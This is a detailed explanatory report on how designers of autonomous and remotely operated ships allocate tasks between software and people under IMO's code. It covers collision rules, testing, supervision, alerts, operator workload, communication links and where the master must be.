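Mooring requires people to handle heavy ropes in changing conditions and to improvise when a rope snags, so the container ship keeps its mooring team. IMO allows designers to choose separately how to handle anchoring, towing and mooring. It expects a ship to be able to anchor autonomously or remotely in fallback states and emergencies, even if its crew always moors it by hand.

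Firefighting is harder to place in the table because its allocation depends on who is aboard, which differs between modes. Some extinguishing gases can suffocate people. If nobody is on board, software could release the gas as soon as an independent sensor confirms the fire. A human should decide when a mooring team is on board, because somebody should first check that the space is empty. Software can't fight a fire with hoses in either mode, so IMO calls for procedures for passing information to firefighters from outside the ship. It also calls for monitoring the ship's stability while they work, since water pumped onto a fire can make a ship unstable.

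### Collision rules that resist a formula

Some collision regulations are easy to program. A ship is overtaking if it approaches another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line straight out from its side. Others contain no numbers. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that terms such as "safe distance" and "shall give way" have no standard quantitative definition. A programmer could set a minimum passing distance of one nautical mile, but the ship could not comply in a narrow fairway.

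Rule 2 is the most difficult. It holds the ship responsible for neglecting any precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" requires, even if the ship obeyed every other rule. This is the main source of the duty of good seamanship. Rule 2 also allows for special circumstances, which nobody can fully list in advance, that may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

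Under Rule 17, the ship that has the right of way must at first keep its course and speed. It *may* act once it becomes apparent that the other ship is not giving way properly, and *must* act once the other ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. The rule gives no distance or time for either moment. The steering rules also mostly describe encounters between two ships, but in a busy strait a ship may have to hold its course for one vessel and turn for another.

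Programmers can handle such conflicts by weighing them. In 2016 Tor Arne Johansen, Tristan Perez and Andrea Cristofaro described a method that simulates a set of possible course and speed changes and picks the one with the lowest cost. In simplified form:

Cost = predicted collision danger + κ × (1 if the manoeuvre breaks a rule, otherwise 0) + cost of the manoeuvre

Here κ is the penalty for breaking a rule. In an invented example, another ship is approaching head-on. The rules call for a turn to starboard, but a small boat lies on that side. The software chooses the turn with the lower score, and the starboard turn scores 40 + 0 + 2 = 42. If κ is 20, a turn to port scores 5 + 20 + 2 = 27, so the software breaks the rule and turns to port. If κ is 50, the port turn scores 5 + 50 + 2 = 57, so the software follows the rule and turns towards the small boat.

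The method gives software a version of Rule 2's exception, but somebody has to choose κ. The ship breaks rules for convenience if κ is too low, and obeys them even when that is dangerous if κ is too high. Other ships also have to predict what it will do, and a turn to port is dangerous if the oncoming ship turns to starboard as the rules require.

Software may still be able to apply a rule that is hard to express as a formula, because it can learn from examples. The designer then has to show that what it has learned is good seamanship. According to the 2025 review, a major safety challenge is verifying that algorithms interpret and apply the regulations reliably.

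People also break the regulations. The same review cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches were the largest contributing factor. The analysis covered only encounters that ended in a collision, so it cannot show how often people break the regulations or whether software would break them less often.

### Testing software against the rules

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) presents a test method that looks for situations in which the software fails. The method simulates a ship with a collision-avoidance system among other ships. Each scenario consists of one track for each ship, and the method searches for scenarios in which the ship under test collides with at least one of the others.

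The search is necessary because the number of possible scenarios grows quickly. With three other ships and 100 possible tracks for each, a single route has 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 scenarios. Testers could run them all only if each simulation were very fast, and real traffic allows far more than 100 tracks per ship.

A search of this kind is good at exposing weaknesses but is limited as evidence for an approval. It looks for the worst cases, so the share of scenarios that end in a collision doesn't show how often the ship would collide in ordinary traffic. It also counts only collisions, so a ship that broke the rules by cutting across another's bow would pass if it missed by 50 metres.

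A test of compliance would have to check whether the ship identified its role correctly, when it first acted, whether its turn was large enough for others to notice, and how far away it passed. It would also need many ordinary encounters. If a system breaks no rules in 300 encounters that fairly represent its route, testers can be 95% confident only that its true breach rate is below about 1%. A ship with 20 encounters a day could still break a rule every five days on average. A figure such as "100% compliant" therefore means little without the number of encounters, how the testers chose them, and how they turned terms like "safe distance" into numbers.

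Good results in a simulator may not carry over to the sea, where radar picks up waves and other ships behave unexpectedly. *Sim2Sea* (2026) addresses this problem for navigation in congested waters. IMO recommends simulations or model tests before full-scale trials but does not accept simulation as a substitute for them. Until a designer has convincing results from both simulations and full-scale trials, it seems prudent to let software decide in simple encounters and refer the rest to a person. The software must then detect early enough which encounters are not simple.

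### The task allocation summary

The task allocation summary records the designer's choices. According to IMO, it describes how functions and tasks are shared between people and systems in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. A reviewer must be able to evaluate the human operators' workload and "cognitive support".

The Code doesn't define "abnormal". EMSA's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021) uses the word for a disturbance in normal operation that could result in an accident. On the container ship, a failed cooling pump would be abnormal and a fire would be an emergency. The allocation may differ in each condition. For example, software might handle the pumps alone in normal operation but call an engineer when one fails.

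The Code does not define cognitive support either. The term presumably means anything that helps a person understand the situation and decide what to do, such as a display of the planned turn. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) concerns contrastive explanations, which compare the software's choice with an alternative, for example by explaining why the ship should turn instead of slowing down. These explanations could help a remote operator who has to approve the turn, but they take time to read, so a reviewer should consider support and workload together.

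The designer submits the summary for preliminary design approval and again for final approval, and updates it if the approved concept later changes. The Administration uses it to set crew numbers and determine what extra training the onboard crew needs. Testing takes place between the two approvals, and IMO wants remote operators to take part. Workload figures from before testing are largely estimates, so the final version should include what the operators experienced during the tests.

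EMSA's 2020 framework has a useful table format. Each person has a label, such as "remote operator 1", so a reviewer can find all of that person's work across the table. The table also records who supports an action without performing or supervising it. In the framework's example, software calculates the ship's arrival time, but a remote operator must first load the traffic regulations, a job that would be left out if the table listed only performers and supervisors.

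### When every row works but the person can't cope

Suppose the container ship is ten minutes from the fairway, and remote operator 1 has these tasks:

| Task | Situation | Attention needed in the ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Check and approve course changes | Normal | 4 minutes |
| Talk to the port and the pilot | Normal | 3 minutes |
| Investigate a cooling-water alarm | Abnormal | 4 minutes |

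Each task fits easily into ten minutes, but together they take 11. An hourly average would hide this overload, because if the operator has only one minute of work in each of the other five ten-minute periods, the total is 16 minutes out of 60, or 27%.

Assigning the alarm to an engineer, remote operator 2, reduces the first operator's load to seven minutes in every ten. If the company adds a second ship with the same tasks and both arrive at once, the first operator has 14 minutes of work in every ten, even though the allocation for each ship is sound. Rizvanolli and John use a similar case of two ships at different stages of their voyages, and warn that the centre's workload would rise substantially if both reached port together. The company could stagger the arrivals, add an operator, or limit the number of ships in the fairway at one time.

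The work may be unmanageable even if the total is below ten minutes. If the pilot calls just as the software requests approval for an urgent turn, one of them has to wait. A reviewer therefore needs to know how long each task can wait as well as how long it takes. When an emergency alarm sounds, IMO expects dedicated human operators, including the master, to be able to take control until the emergency is over. If remote operator 1 is one of them, someone else has to take over that operator's other work.

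### Recent methods for ships

Researchers have begun to adapt allocation methods to ships, though most of these methods address only one part of the problem. The scheduling program that Rizvanolli and John used is most useful for working out how many people are needed, because it places tasks in half-hour slots and shows when they coincide. It requires a list of tasks and qualifications, so the designer has to choose between human and software before using it.

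Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Team task complexity analysis in MASS operation using a fuzzy TOPSIS method*, compared nine tasks for teams split between ship and shore. They scored each task on its actions, its logical structure, the information it needs and the instruments involved. The scores are based on entropy, a measure of variety. In the simplest form of entropy, a task whose steps are all of one kind scores 0, and a task whose steps are spread evenly over four kinds scores log₂ 4 = 2. They then combined the scores, with weights based partly on expert opinion and partly on the data, and ranked the tasks by how close they came to an ideal reference point. Tasks requiring collaboration within the team ranked as the most complex.

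That result supports Dekker and Woods, since splitting a job between agents creates a need for collaboration. But the method is designed to measure the task, not the person doing it, so a high score does not show that an operator would fail or that software would do better.

Theotokatos (2025) describes a method for mapping how people and machines interact in remote control centres. It draws on System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a technique for finding ways an action could be unsafe, for example by coming too late or not at all. The analysis can reveal a dangerous handover between two agents whose individual tasks look safe.

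Few of these methods have been tested with people doing the work. *Human-Machine Function Allocation Method for Submersible Fault Detection Tasks* describes one that has, designed for an officer whose workload is uneven because faults arrive irregularly. The researchers used task complexity to choose a level of automation, then tested it on 15 people, measuring their performance, their physical state and their own ratings. The sample is small and submersibles differ from cargo ships, but a company could run the same kind of trial in a remote centre before it settles the task allocation summary.

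The Chinese review *智能船舶人机共融航行控制技术研究现状与展望*, on navigation control shared between people and software, covers systems that adjust each one's authority as conditions change. Such a system could relieve an overloaded operator, but it is hard to reconcile with a document that names an agent for each action. The designer would have to list every division of authority the system may choose, and the operator would need to know at each moment which one applied.

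## Supervising a function and being able to intervene

The ConOps has to name a *performing agent* and a *supervising agent* for every autonomous or remotely operated function. The performing agent carries out a control action, and the supervising agent watches it and can step in. When the container ship is in open water, software tracks the freighter and moves the rudder while a remote operator supervises.

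A supervisor has to be able to see what the ship is doing and to intervene. Someone who can see the radar picture but can't change the ship's course is only an observer, and an override button is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the ship is doing. How closely the supervisor has to watch is less clear. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020), part of EMSA's SAFEMASS project, defines supervision as overseeing a system "periodically or continuously" while standing by to intervene, but periodic and continuous oversight are very different jobs.

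### Approving, watching and being on call

An operator may approve each decision before the software acts on it, watch continuously while the software acts by itself, or be on call and do other work until the software requests help.

| Form of supervision | If the person does nothing | Failures the person can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | The software does not carry out its proposal | Bad proposals |
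| Watching continuously | The software acts | Bad actions, and things the software has overlooked |
| Being on call | The software acts until it reaches its limits | Only those that set off an alert |

An operator who approves the software's proposed turns also has to keep watching between requests. If the software misses a small boat, it proposes no turn, and the operator has nothing to approve or reject. Because approving a turn counts as deciding, the task allocation summary should list the approver as the performing agent for the decision and the supervising agent for the rest.

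The literature often uses one term for both watching a system and being on call. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* describes two roles within "remote supervision": a backup operator, who evaluates incoming information and decides whether to take over, and an operator who stays on standby until the system issues a request. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) reports that RBAT, EMSA's risk assessment method, similarly distinguishes active from passive supervision. A ConOps that specifies only "supervised from shore" could mean either role.

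Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud conclude that less reliable software needs more active supervision. If the operator is only on call, the software must above all be reliable at recognising when it needs help. IMO expects each autonomous system to detect whether it is still within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its makers intended it to work. This is easy for wind, which the ship can measure, but much harder when the software encounters a type of boat it has never learned to recognise.

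### ISO's four control modes

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a vocabulary for autonomous ships, the technical specification ISO/TS 23860. ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (2022) names four operator control modes: monitoring, strategic control, tactical control and direct control. They describe what the operator does to the ship, so this is yet another meaning of "mode". On the container ship they might look like this:

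| Control mode | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Follows what the ship is doing without changing it | Watching its track and engine temperatures |
| Strategic control | Changes the aims of the voyage | Delaying the arrival by two hours because the berth is occupied |
| Tactical control | Changes how the ship pursues those aims in the present situation | Telling the software to pass behind a group of fishing boats |
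| Direct control | Controls a specific function or parameter | Moving a waypoint; changing which pump is on standby |

The examples of direct control follow ISO's own, which EMSA reproduces in a glossary. "Direct control" need not mean that a person has the helm, because after the operator moves a waypoint, the software still steers the ship there. The boundary with tactical control is also blurred, because an operator might move a waypoint in order to pass behind the fishing boats. It is safer for a ConOps to list the commands an operator may give than to rely on the term "direct control".

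The control modes also don't specify how closely the operator monitors the ship. An operator on call might set the arrival time at the start of a shift, which is strategic control, and then neither command nor monitor the ship for hours. Another might also give no commands during those hours but watch the screen throughout. A complete description should include both the available commands and the form of supervision.

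### Software that supervises software

A supervising agent can be software, so one program may supervise another. The clearest example in the Code is the stability control system, which continuously assesses whether the ship is stable enough to stay upright. IMO wants "an independent/supervising function, or human operator" to be able to supervise this system continuously and detect when it fails or performs badly.

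The slash makes it unclear whether the supervising function must be independent, but a checker that shares the weaknesses of the system it checks is of limited use. Suppose the collision-avoidance software misses one vessel in 1,000, and a second program checking it misses one in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same vessel once in 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 encounters. Now suppose half of the first program's failures come from fog on a camera that both programs use. Fog then causes both to miss the vessel in one encounter out of 2,000, so adding the checker only about halves the number of missed vessels.

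IMO does not define independence for this purpose. A designer could reasonably aim for separate sensors, a separate power supply and software written by a different team, and should explain any part the two systems share. The same test applies to people. Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud point out that remote operators rely largely on the same data as the software, so they can identify an object the software has missed only if the display gives them something they can interpret and the software can't. A live camera picture might provide that.

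The Code's provisions on human oversight apply to every autonomous function, so a function supervised by software also needs a human supervisor. The table of modes should name both.

### What paragraphs 8.7 and 10.7 require

Under paragraph 8.7, the onboard crew and remote operators who manage the ship's operation should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise the system, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it if required. The master needs the means to intervene in every mode.

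Under paragraph 10.7, the software should give operators accurate, timely and unambiguous information and show the status of its tasks so that they can check its behaviour at any time. Operators should be able to adjust or override the software soon enough to minimise risk and disruption, and should get feedback on their actions.

In the encounter with the freighter, the display might show that the software has identified it on the starboard side, has concluded that the container ship must give way, and will turn 30 degrees to starboard in two minutes. The remote operator can compare this with the radar. If the operator disagrees and takes over, the display should confirm that the ship is now following the operator's commands. Without that confirmation, the operator may assume the software is still steering after taking over, or assume they have control when the software is still steering.

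For navigation, IMO adds that the means of override should be simple, take effect immediately and be independent of the systems they control. A button on the navigation program's own screen would not be independent, because it would stop working if the program froze.

### Whether somebody has to watch all the time

Paragraph 8.7.2 contains the most difficult requirement, that the people responsible should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions without risk to the outcome of the task. Two arrangements that companies would like to use make this requirement hard to meet. In one, a single remote operator looks after several ships. In the other, the crew is on board but the bridge is empty at night, and the officer on duty sleeps with an alarm beside the bed.

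Read strictly, the paragraph rules out both a sleeping officer, who is not prepared to take over, and an operator steering one ship through a fairway, who is not able to take over another. Paragraph 10.7 supports this reading by referring to checking the software "at any time during operations", as does IMO's expectation of an effective watch, with duties that keep people attentive.

On a more permissive reading, enough warning satisfies the requirement. Paragraph 8.7.4 calls for "ample time and sufficient information" for people to establish situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what is happening around the ship and what will probably happen next, before they assume responsibility. This provision would have little purpose if they already had to be following the situation. IMO also clearly expects remote centres to handle several ships, because it sets out how alerts from different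 ships should be sorted. The requirement for an immediate override doesn't prove the stricter reading, because it applies to the equipment and can be met while the operator is elsewhere.

An earlier proposal to IMO used a similar phrase, under which the operator is "always informed" of the system's decisions. Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud took this to mean that the operator always has access to the information, partly because nobody could follow every decision on three ships at once. That reason is weak, because they assume that the arrangement is acceptable and fit the wording to it.

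The permissive reading still fits the Code better as a whole, but it is more demanding than it may appear. It amounts to Rødseth's condition for constrained autonomy, which is that in every situation that needs a human, the ship must stay safe for longer than the operator needs to respond. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked master mariners how long that might be. The condition fails whenever the software doesn't detect that a human is needed, because the operator then gets no warning. It also fails if the operator cannot connect to the ship. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, concluded for inland shipping that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback for a lost connection.

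The operator must also be free when the warning comes. Suppose each of three ships needs the operator's full attention 5% of the time, at unrelated moments. Two or more ships will then need the operator at once about 0.7% of the time, or ten minutes a day. With six ships, the figure rises to 3.3%, or 47 minutes a day. In practice the moments will often coincide, because fog or a failed satellite link can affect several ships together. A company relying on warning time therefore has to show what the second ship does while it waits for the operator.

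A ship with an empty bridge must also comply with the collision regulations, and Rule 5 requires a proper lookout by sight and hearing at all times. An Administration that accepts a sleeping officer under paragraph 8.7 would still have to decide whether cameras and microphones meet that requirement. Two Administrations could decide differently, so a company should settle the question with the ship's Administration before it designs the bridge.

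### Getting an alert to the right person

An operator on call depends entirely on alerts, and even an operator who watches continuously will miss things without them. IMO wants an audible alert to lead people to the task station, which has the screen and controls for the function that raised the alert. Only the operator in charge of the task should be able to acknowledge or silence it. Other stations may display the alert for information and should show what the operator in charge has done about it. The master should receive alerts at all times.

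Suppose the container ship's software detects an object it can't identify. The alert sounds at the station of remote operator 1, who is supervising collision avoidance. It may also appear on the engineer's screen, but the engineer can't silence it. This prevents a common failure in which one person turns off an alarm and everybody else assumes somebody is dealing with the problem.

When a function's supervisor changes, its alerts must go to the new supervisor. If a remote operator hands collision avoidance to an officer on board but the alerts still sound only ashore, the officer who can act won't hear them. The table of modes should therefore show where each function's alerts go in each mode. For a supervisor on call, it should also name the device that carries the alert and who is alerted next if nobody responds. IMO has a similar requirement for fire alarms. If nobody acknowledges the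 alarm, a secondary alarm must sound automatically at the control stations and throughout the ship.

A centre with several ships needs to sort alerts by ship and be able to pass one ship's alerts to another station. A problem that affects more than one ship counts as an alarm. IMO also wants as few alerts as possible, ideally one per situation, because a single failure can set off dozens. For example, a failed generator might trigger separate alerts from the pumps, the cooling system and the radar, and these might hide the generator alert that explains them.

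### The SAFEMASS hazard studies

EMSA's SAFEMASS project examined the two arrangements that are hard to reconcile with paragraph 8.7.2. For each, DNV GL held a two-day workshop with industry experts to identify hazards, then used fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to its possible causes.

Øie, Norstein and colleagues (2020) studied the empty bridge. They considered a short-route passenger ship, a short-sea cargo ship and an ocean-going cargo ship, all highly automated, with qualified operators on board and no monitoring from shore. The operator carried a portable alarm. The study breaks a successful intervention into several steps, and each can fail:

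- The system has to raise an alert, but the designers may have set its limits wrongly or not at all.
- The operator has to notice the alert, but the engine room may be noisy or the battery flat.
- The operator has to get to the bridge, but may be inside a tank, or may ignore the call because the software has always coped before.
- The operator has to understand the situation quickly, from displays that may not have been designed for this.
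- The operator has to act correctly, possibly with skills that have faded from lack of use.

An operator who distrusts the software, or is confused about which mode it is in, could also override it when it is doing the right thing. Smaller failures can also combine into a serious problem. In one of the study's examples, a damaged cargo hatch seems unimportant until poor route planning takes the ship into a storm and waves break over the deck.

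Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud studied three identical uncrewed ships on a route between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn. One bridge operator and one engine operator supervised all three from shore. The main concern was that the software could fail to detect an object and therefore raise no alarm, and that the operator, whose attention is divided between three ships, may not see it either. They recommend strict limits on how many ships people may control manually at once, an off-duty operator on call, and enough cross-training for the engine operator to supervise navigation temporarily. They also suggest that a critical event on one ship should automatically put the others into a safe state so that the operator can deal with the emergency.

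These studies are useful as checklists for a ConOps, but they are weaker evidence of how safe either arrangement is, because the experts had little data and did not try to estimate how often any of the failures would occur. Kirsty Lynch and colleagues at the University of Southampton have instead studied remote operators' errors in incidents with uncrewed aircraft, which have a much longer operating record than uncrewed ships. The comparison is limited because a ship's operator usually has more time but also more traffic to interpret.

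### Experiments on attention and intervention

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024), Veitch, Alsos and colleagues tested 32 people in a simulator, some of them navigators and the others video gamers. They also varied the length of passive monitoring (5 or 30 minutes), the number of vessels (one or three), the time available to act (20 or 60 seconds), and whether a decision support system was available.

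Each participant had to intervene twice. In the first case, the software detected a critical event and handed over control, as it would to an operator on call. In the second, the participant had to detect the event and take over, as an operator on continuous watch would. Participants performed worse when they had three vessels, less time or no decision support. Longer monitoring made them more bored but had only minor effects on their performance. Neither navigators nor gamers performed better overall.

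The result on time supports IMO's call for "ample time", and the result on vessels is a reason to test before giving an operator more ships. The finding on boredom offers limited reassurance, because half an hour is short compared with a normal watch of several hours. Every participant also did the handover first, so by the second event they had practised intervening and had reason to expect more trouble.

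*Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* reports more worrying results about attention. In this 2025 experiment at Newcastle University, 60 seafarers each kept watch on a simulated bridge while doing paperwork. Half were qualified officers and half were cadets with at least 12 months' experience. The gyrocompass began to drift 12.5 minutes into the exercise. The autopilot followed it, turning the ship to port by one degree a minute while the main display still showed the original heading. A second gyrocompass showed the true heading. After another 12.5 minutes, an alarm sounded because the ship was too far off its track, and the exercise ended five minutes later.

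Only 18 of the 60 participants recognised the fault, nine of them before the alarm. Of the 51 who were still unaware of it when the alarm sounded, 42 had not recognised it by the end. The alarm reached the right person in every case, so correct routing does not ensure that the person recognises the fault. The simulator also sounded other alarms every five minutes to imitate a real bridge, and some participants may have thought this one was routine.

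Before the exercise, half of the participants watched a five-minute video about staying aware of the situation and not trusting automation too readily. The other half watched one about the technology. The first group was better at recognising and diagnosing the fault, with no apparent increase in workload. This is encouraging for such a simple measure, but a warning about complacency minutes before a test may work partly as a hint, and the result doesn't show whether the video would still help six months later.

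### How many ships one operator can watch

In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) expects one operator to oversee several ships on long ocean passages. The experiment by Veitch and colleagues compared only overseeing one vessel with overseeing three, so it can't show the maximum number one operator can handle.

For MEGURI 2040, Japan's programme for uncrewed ships, Murai's *Multi-vessel Monitoring* (2026) used an eye tracker and heart sensors to study a captain monitoring replayed data from four vessels in six scenarios. The captain's gaze depended on how congested the waters were, while mental workload stayed stable. Murai adds that the operator needs experience of the ship and the sea area. Data from different ships may also arrive with different delays, so an operator has to combine pictures of slightly different moments.

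A stable workload is only partly reassuring, because people watching a replay can't intervene and so never have to steer one ship while monitoring three others. In the simulator study *遠隔操船における複数隻監視の基礎的研究* (2026), participants had to make decisions while monitoring either one vessel or several. Safe collision avoidance depended both on making a good first judgement and on reassessing it as the situation changed. An operator with several ships may decide correctly about one, turn to the next and not return to the first in time to reassess it.

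According to *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), no known published work demonstrates that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. The paper's display is meant to make this feasible, but the researchers tested it with only one vessel. Better displays may well help. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), touch cues, with or without visual ones, made people supervising ground and aerial vehicles more aware of hazards than visual cues alone did, without increasing their workload. Vibration might also direct a remote operator's attention to the right ship, though the result may not carry over to a long night watch.

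Until better evidence exists, a company that wants one operator to supervise several ships should probably start with one ship and run a separate trial for each ship it adds.

### What simulators cannot show

Most of this evidence comes from simulators or expert judgement, and there is little of it. A review of human factors and automation by Saghafian and colleagues included 223 articles from 2013 to 2023, of which only 15 concerned the maritime sector.

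Simulators are useful for comparing displays or warning times, because every participant can face the same emergency, but they are poorly suited to measuring vigilance. Participants know they are in an experiment, so they expect something to go wrong. A remote operator may supervise hundreds of uneventful voyages before the software fails, and come to trust it for good reasons. An experiment lasting an afternoon can't reproduce that trust or the gradual loss of skills that comes with it.

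A short run of successful interventions is weak evidence of reliability, as it is in tests of collision-avoidance software. If all 32 people in an experiment intervened successfully, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9% at the 95% confidence level, which is far too high for a ship that needs someone to intervene every week.

Simulators also leave out some of what makes remote work difficult. An officer on board can feel the ship roll and hear changes in the engine. *Proposed Competency Requirements and Training Curriculum for RO* (Kondo, 2026) lists the ability to picture the effects of wind from data on a screen among the skills that remote operators need beyond those of seafarers. A simulator can test this only as well as it models the wind, the ship and the delays in the data link. Trials at sea with a crew on board as a safeguard would be more realistic, and they would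 be especially useful if the company recorded every alert, how long the operator took to respond, and the problems that the crew noticed first.

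## Placing people and control on board or ashore

The ConOps has to state where each agent is located. Location affects how well a person can do the job. An officer on the container ship's bridge can send someone to investigate a strange noise. A remote operator doing the same work depends on sensors, a communication link and whoever is near enough to reach the ship.

### What a remote operator can't see, hear or feel

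Jung, Harre and colleagues studied this move ashore for EMSA in *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (2023), using interviews, workshops and observation on ships. They considered a feeder (a small container ship on short routes), a ferry carrying passengers and vehicles, and a bulk carrier on long voyages.

Navigators said that in confined waters they judge the situation partly by the feel of the ship, for example where a shifting sandbank has left little water under the keel. When berthing, they line up objects they can see to judge the ship's position. A ferry operator described deliberately letting the ship scrape along the fenders when leaving the berth, because the wind would catch it as soon as it left shelter. The crew judge this manoeuvre from a camera picture and the feel of the contact. Engineers often notice a change in an engine's sound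 before any other sign that it is running badly.

Sensors can replace some of these cues. The British *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* expects operators to work out the ship's motion from inertial sensors and to know the limits of their cameras and microphones. However, reading a number takes more attention than feeling a vibration. Jung and colleagues think pictures alone will probably not be enough, and that operators may also need sound and touch to avoid overload. Their evidence comes from the opinions of experienced people, which identify the cues that matter but don't measure how much worse operators perform without them.

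A camera at the bow can also show water that stacked containers hide from the bridge. A designer could therefore list, for each function, the cues an officer on board would use and what the remote operator will have instead.

### Repairs and emergencies

Jung and colleagues conclude that maintenance at sea requires people on board, so the ship's route largely determines how long it can sail without them. A ferry can pick up a riding crew, technicians who travel with the ship temporarily, at any port call. A feeder's port calls are short, so some maintenance has to happen at sea. A bulk carrier on long voyages would need a permanent crew for most of its maintenance, even if people ashore did all the steering.

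Braga and Fjørtoft (2025), in *MASS operations in port calls*, expect maintenance of autonomous ships at sea to involve little more than inspections, software updates and minor repairs. Doing the rest in port could make port calls longer and more expensive. They suggest separate berths where a ship could undergo maintenance without blocking a working quay, but there is no business case for these yet.

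Emergency response is harder to move ashore. According to Jung and colleagues, a remote centre can deal with emergencies only to a limited extent, mainly where the ship has automated systems such as fire extinguishers. Its staff would struggle to assess structural damage or flooding. The researchers recommend a separate emergency team with its own control station, so that a fire on one ship does not distract the people operating the others.

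As a general limit, IMO says a remote operator should have only tasks that can be done safely and effectively from the centre. The Administration can also require a particular task to stay on board.

### What the link has to provide

The requirements for the link between ship and centre depend on the mode of operation, and IMO wants the company to establish them for each mode and voyage phase. The table uses invented figures to show what these requirements might be for the container ship.

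| Requirement | Open water: software steers, remote operator supervises | Fairway: remote operator steers |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth (data per second) | 5 megabits: radar, ship data, one camera | 26 megabits: six cameras, radar, sound |
| Longest delay, there and back | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Integrity | Ship rejects altered commands and unknown senders | The same |
| After a single failure | 5 megabits still available | 26 megabits still available |
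| First priority if capacity falls | Alerts and override commands | Steering commands and the forward camera |

IMO requires connectivity to stay "at capacity" after a single failure, so a spare link that carries only part of the data is not enough. For example, two links of 20 megabits each together provide more than the 26 needed in the fairway, but if one fails, the other can't carry the load. The links also need to be independent, because two satellite antennas on one power supply can fail together, and heavy rain may weaken both.

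The ConOps has to include an order of priority for data sent over the link. Without that order, a routine upload of engine records could compete with the camera picture for bandwidth when the link slows down. The order may change with the mode, because the forward camera matters more to someone steering the ship than to someone planning the next day's arrival.

The British framework expects an operator to confirm before a task that there is enough bandwidth, and to stop the task if the ship needs more than is safely available. It also expects operators to consider weather and coverage forecasts, and the licences that allow them to use a network.

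A shipping company has limited control over a satellite network that it shares with other customers. When the Maritime Safety Committee discussed the Code in May 2026, IMO recorded the view that the Code did not deal sufficiently with connectivity and network governance. The proposed remedies were to analyse network capacity and to introduce oversight similar to that of the GMDSS, the international radio system for distress and safety. Until something like this exists, an Administration has to rely largely on the company's contracts and tests.

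### Steering and setting a route over the same link

Suppose a remote operator is steering the container ship through the fairway at 8 knots, or about 4 metres per second, and a five-metre boat lies stopped ahead. The camera covers 90 degrees with a picture 1,920 pixels wide. The boat must span about ten pixels for the operator to recognise it. Ten pixels cover 10 × 90 / 1,920 = 0.47 degrees, and a five-metre boat spans that angle at about 610 metres, so the operator can first recognise it at about that distance.

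When the link slows down, the video system cuts the picture to 640 pixels wide, which leaves a ninth of the pixels. The boat then doesn't fill ten pixels until it is about 200 metres away. In this example, the ship needs 40 seconds to turn clear, and the link adds two seconds between an event and the ship's earliest response.

| | Full picture | Reduced picture |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the operator recognises the boat | 610 m | 200 m |
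| Time until the ship reaches it | 150 s | 50 s |
| Left after allowing 40 s for the turn | 110 s | 10 s |
| Left after the two-second delay | 108 s | 8 s |

The delay hardly matters when the operator has a good picture, but it takes up a fifth of the time available to think and act when the picture is poor. Anyone writing a concept of operations (ConOps) with separate limits for delay and picture quality should therefore also check the worst combination those limits allow.

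Delay can also cause an operator who is steering continuously to oversteer. If the operator orders a turn and sees no effect for two seconds, they may order more rudder, and the ship then turns too far. *Development of Telexistence on a Ship by Using Satellite Communication* (2017) describes a steering system that accounts for the delay. In a trial at sea, the ship completed a 20-degree change of course within 60 seconds and overshot by less than 5%, or one degree. *Estimating Critical Latency Affecting Ship’s Collision in Remote Maneuvering of Autonomous Ships* proposes using the ship's turning circle, which the researchers measured in a simulator, to estimate the delay that could cause a collision. The critical delay would then differ between ships, so a company can't simply copy the limit from another ship's ConOps.

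The distance between a ship and its remote operator matters much less than the quality of the link. A signal sent through a geostationary satellite travels about 72,000 kilometres up and down, which takes 0.24 seconds whether the operator is in the next port or on another continent. Wärtsilä, a marine technology company, reports that an engineer in San Diego controlled an 80-metre ship 8,000 kilometres away for four hours with no significant delay. Remote control is therefore possible over such a distance, but one short demonstration by a supplier can't establish how often the link would be good enough in regular service.

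Setting a route is much less demanding. Suppose the container ship is in open water at 12 knots, and the operator moves a waypoint that is six nautical miles ahead. The ship will take 30 minutes to get there, so even a one-minute delay makes little difference. The message is tiny, and the operator doesn't need a camera picture to send it. Integrity matters more, because one wrong digit that changes a latitude from 54°10′ to 54°11′ moves the waypoint by a nautical mile. IMO wants the navigation system to confirm to the master that it has received the voyage plan correctly.

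This tolerance for a poor link depends on software on board steering the ship and avoiding collisions. If the same operator also supervises that software, the link has to be good enough for supervision. In each mode, the link therefore has to be good enough for the most demanding task it supports.

### Where the master has to be

The one master responsible for the ship may be on board or in a remote centre. But if crew or other people are on board, IMO states that the master should be on board too, to ensure their safety.

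Suppose a radar fails while the container ship is crossing open water with nobody on board and its master ashore. If the company sends a technician out by launch, the master should be on board too, so the company has to send a qualified master along or leave the repair until port. The technician's arrival also changes the ship's mode, because the definition of a mode includes whether anyone is on board. If the approved table contains only an uncrewed mode for open water, the ship has no approved mode with a technician aboard, even though the software and remote operators are working as before.

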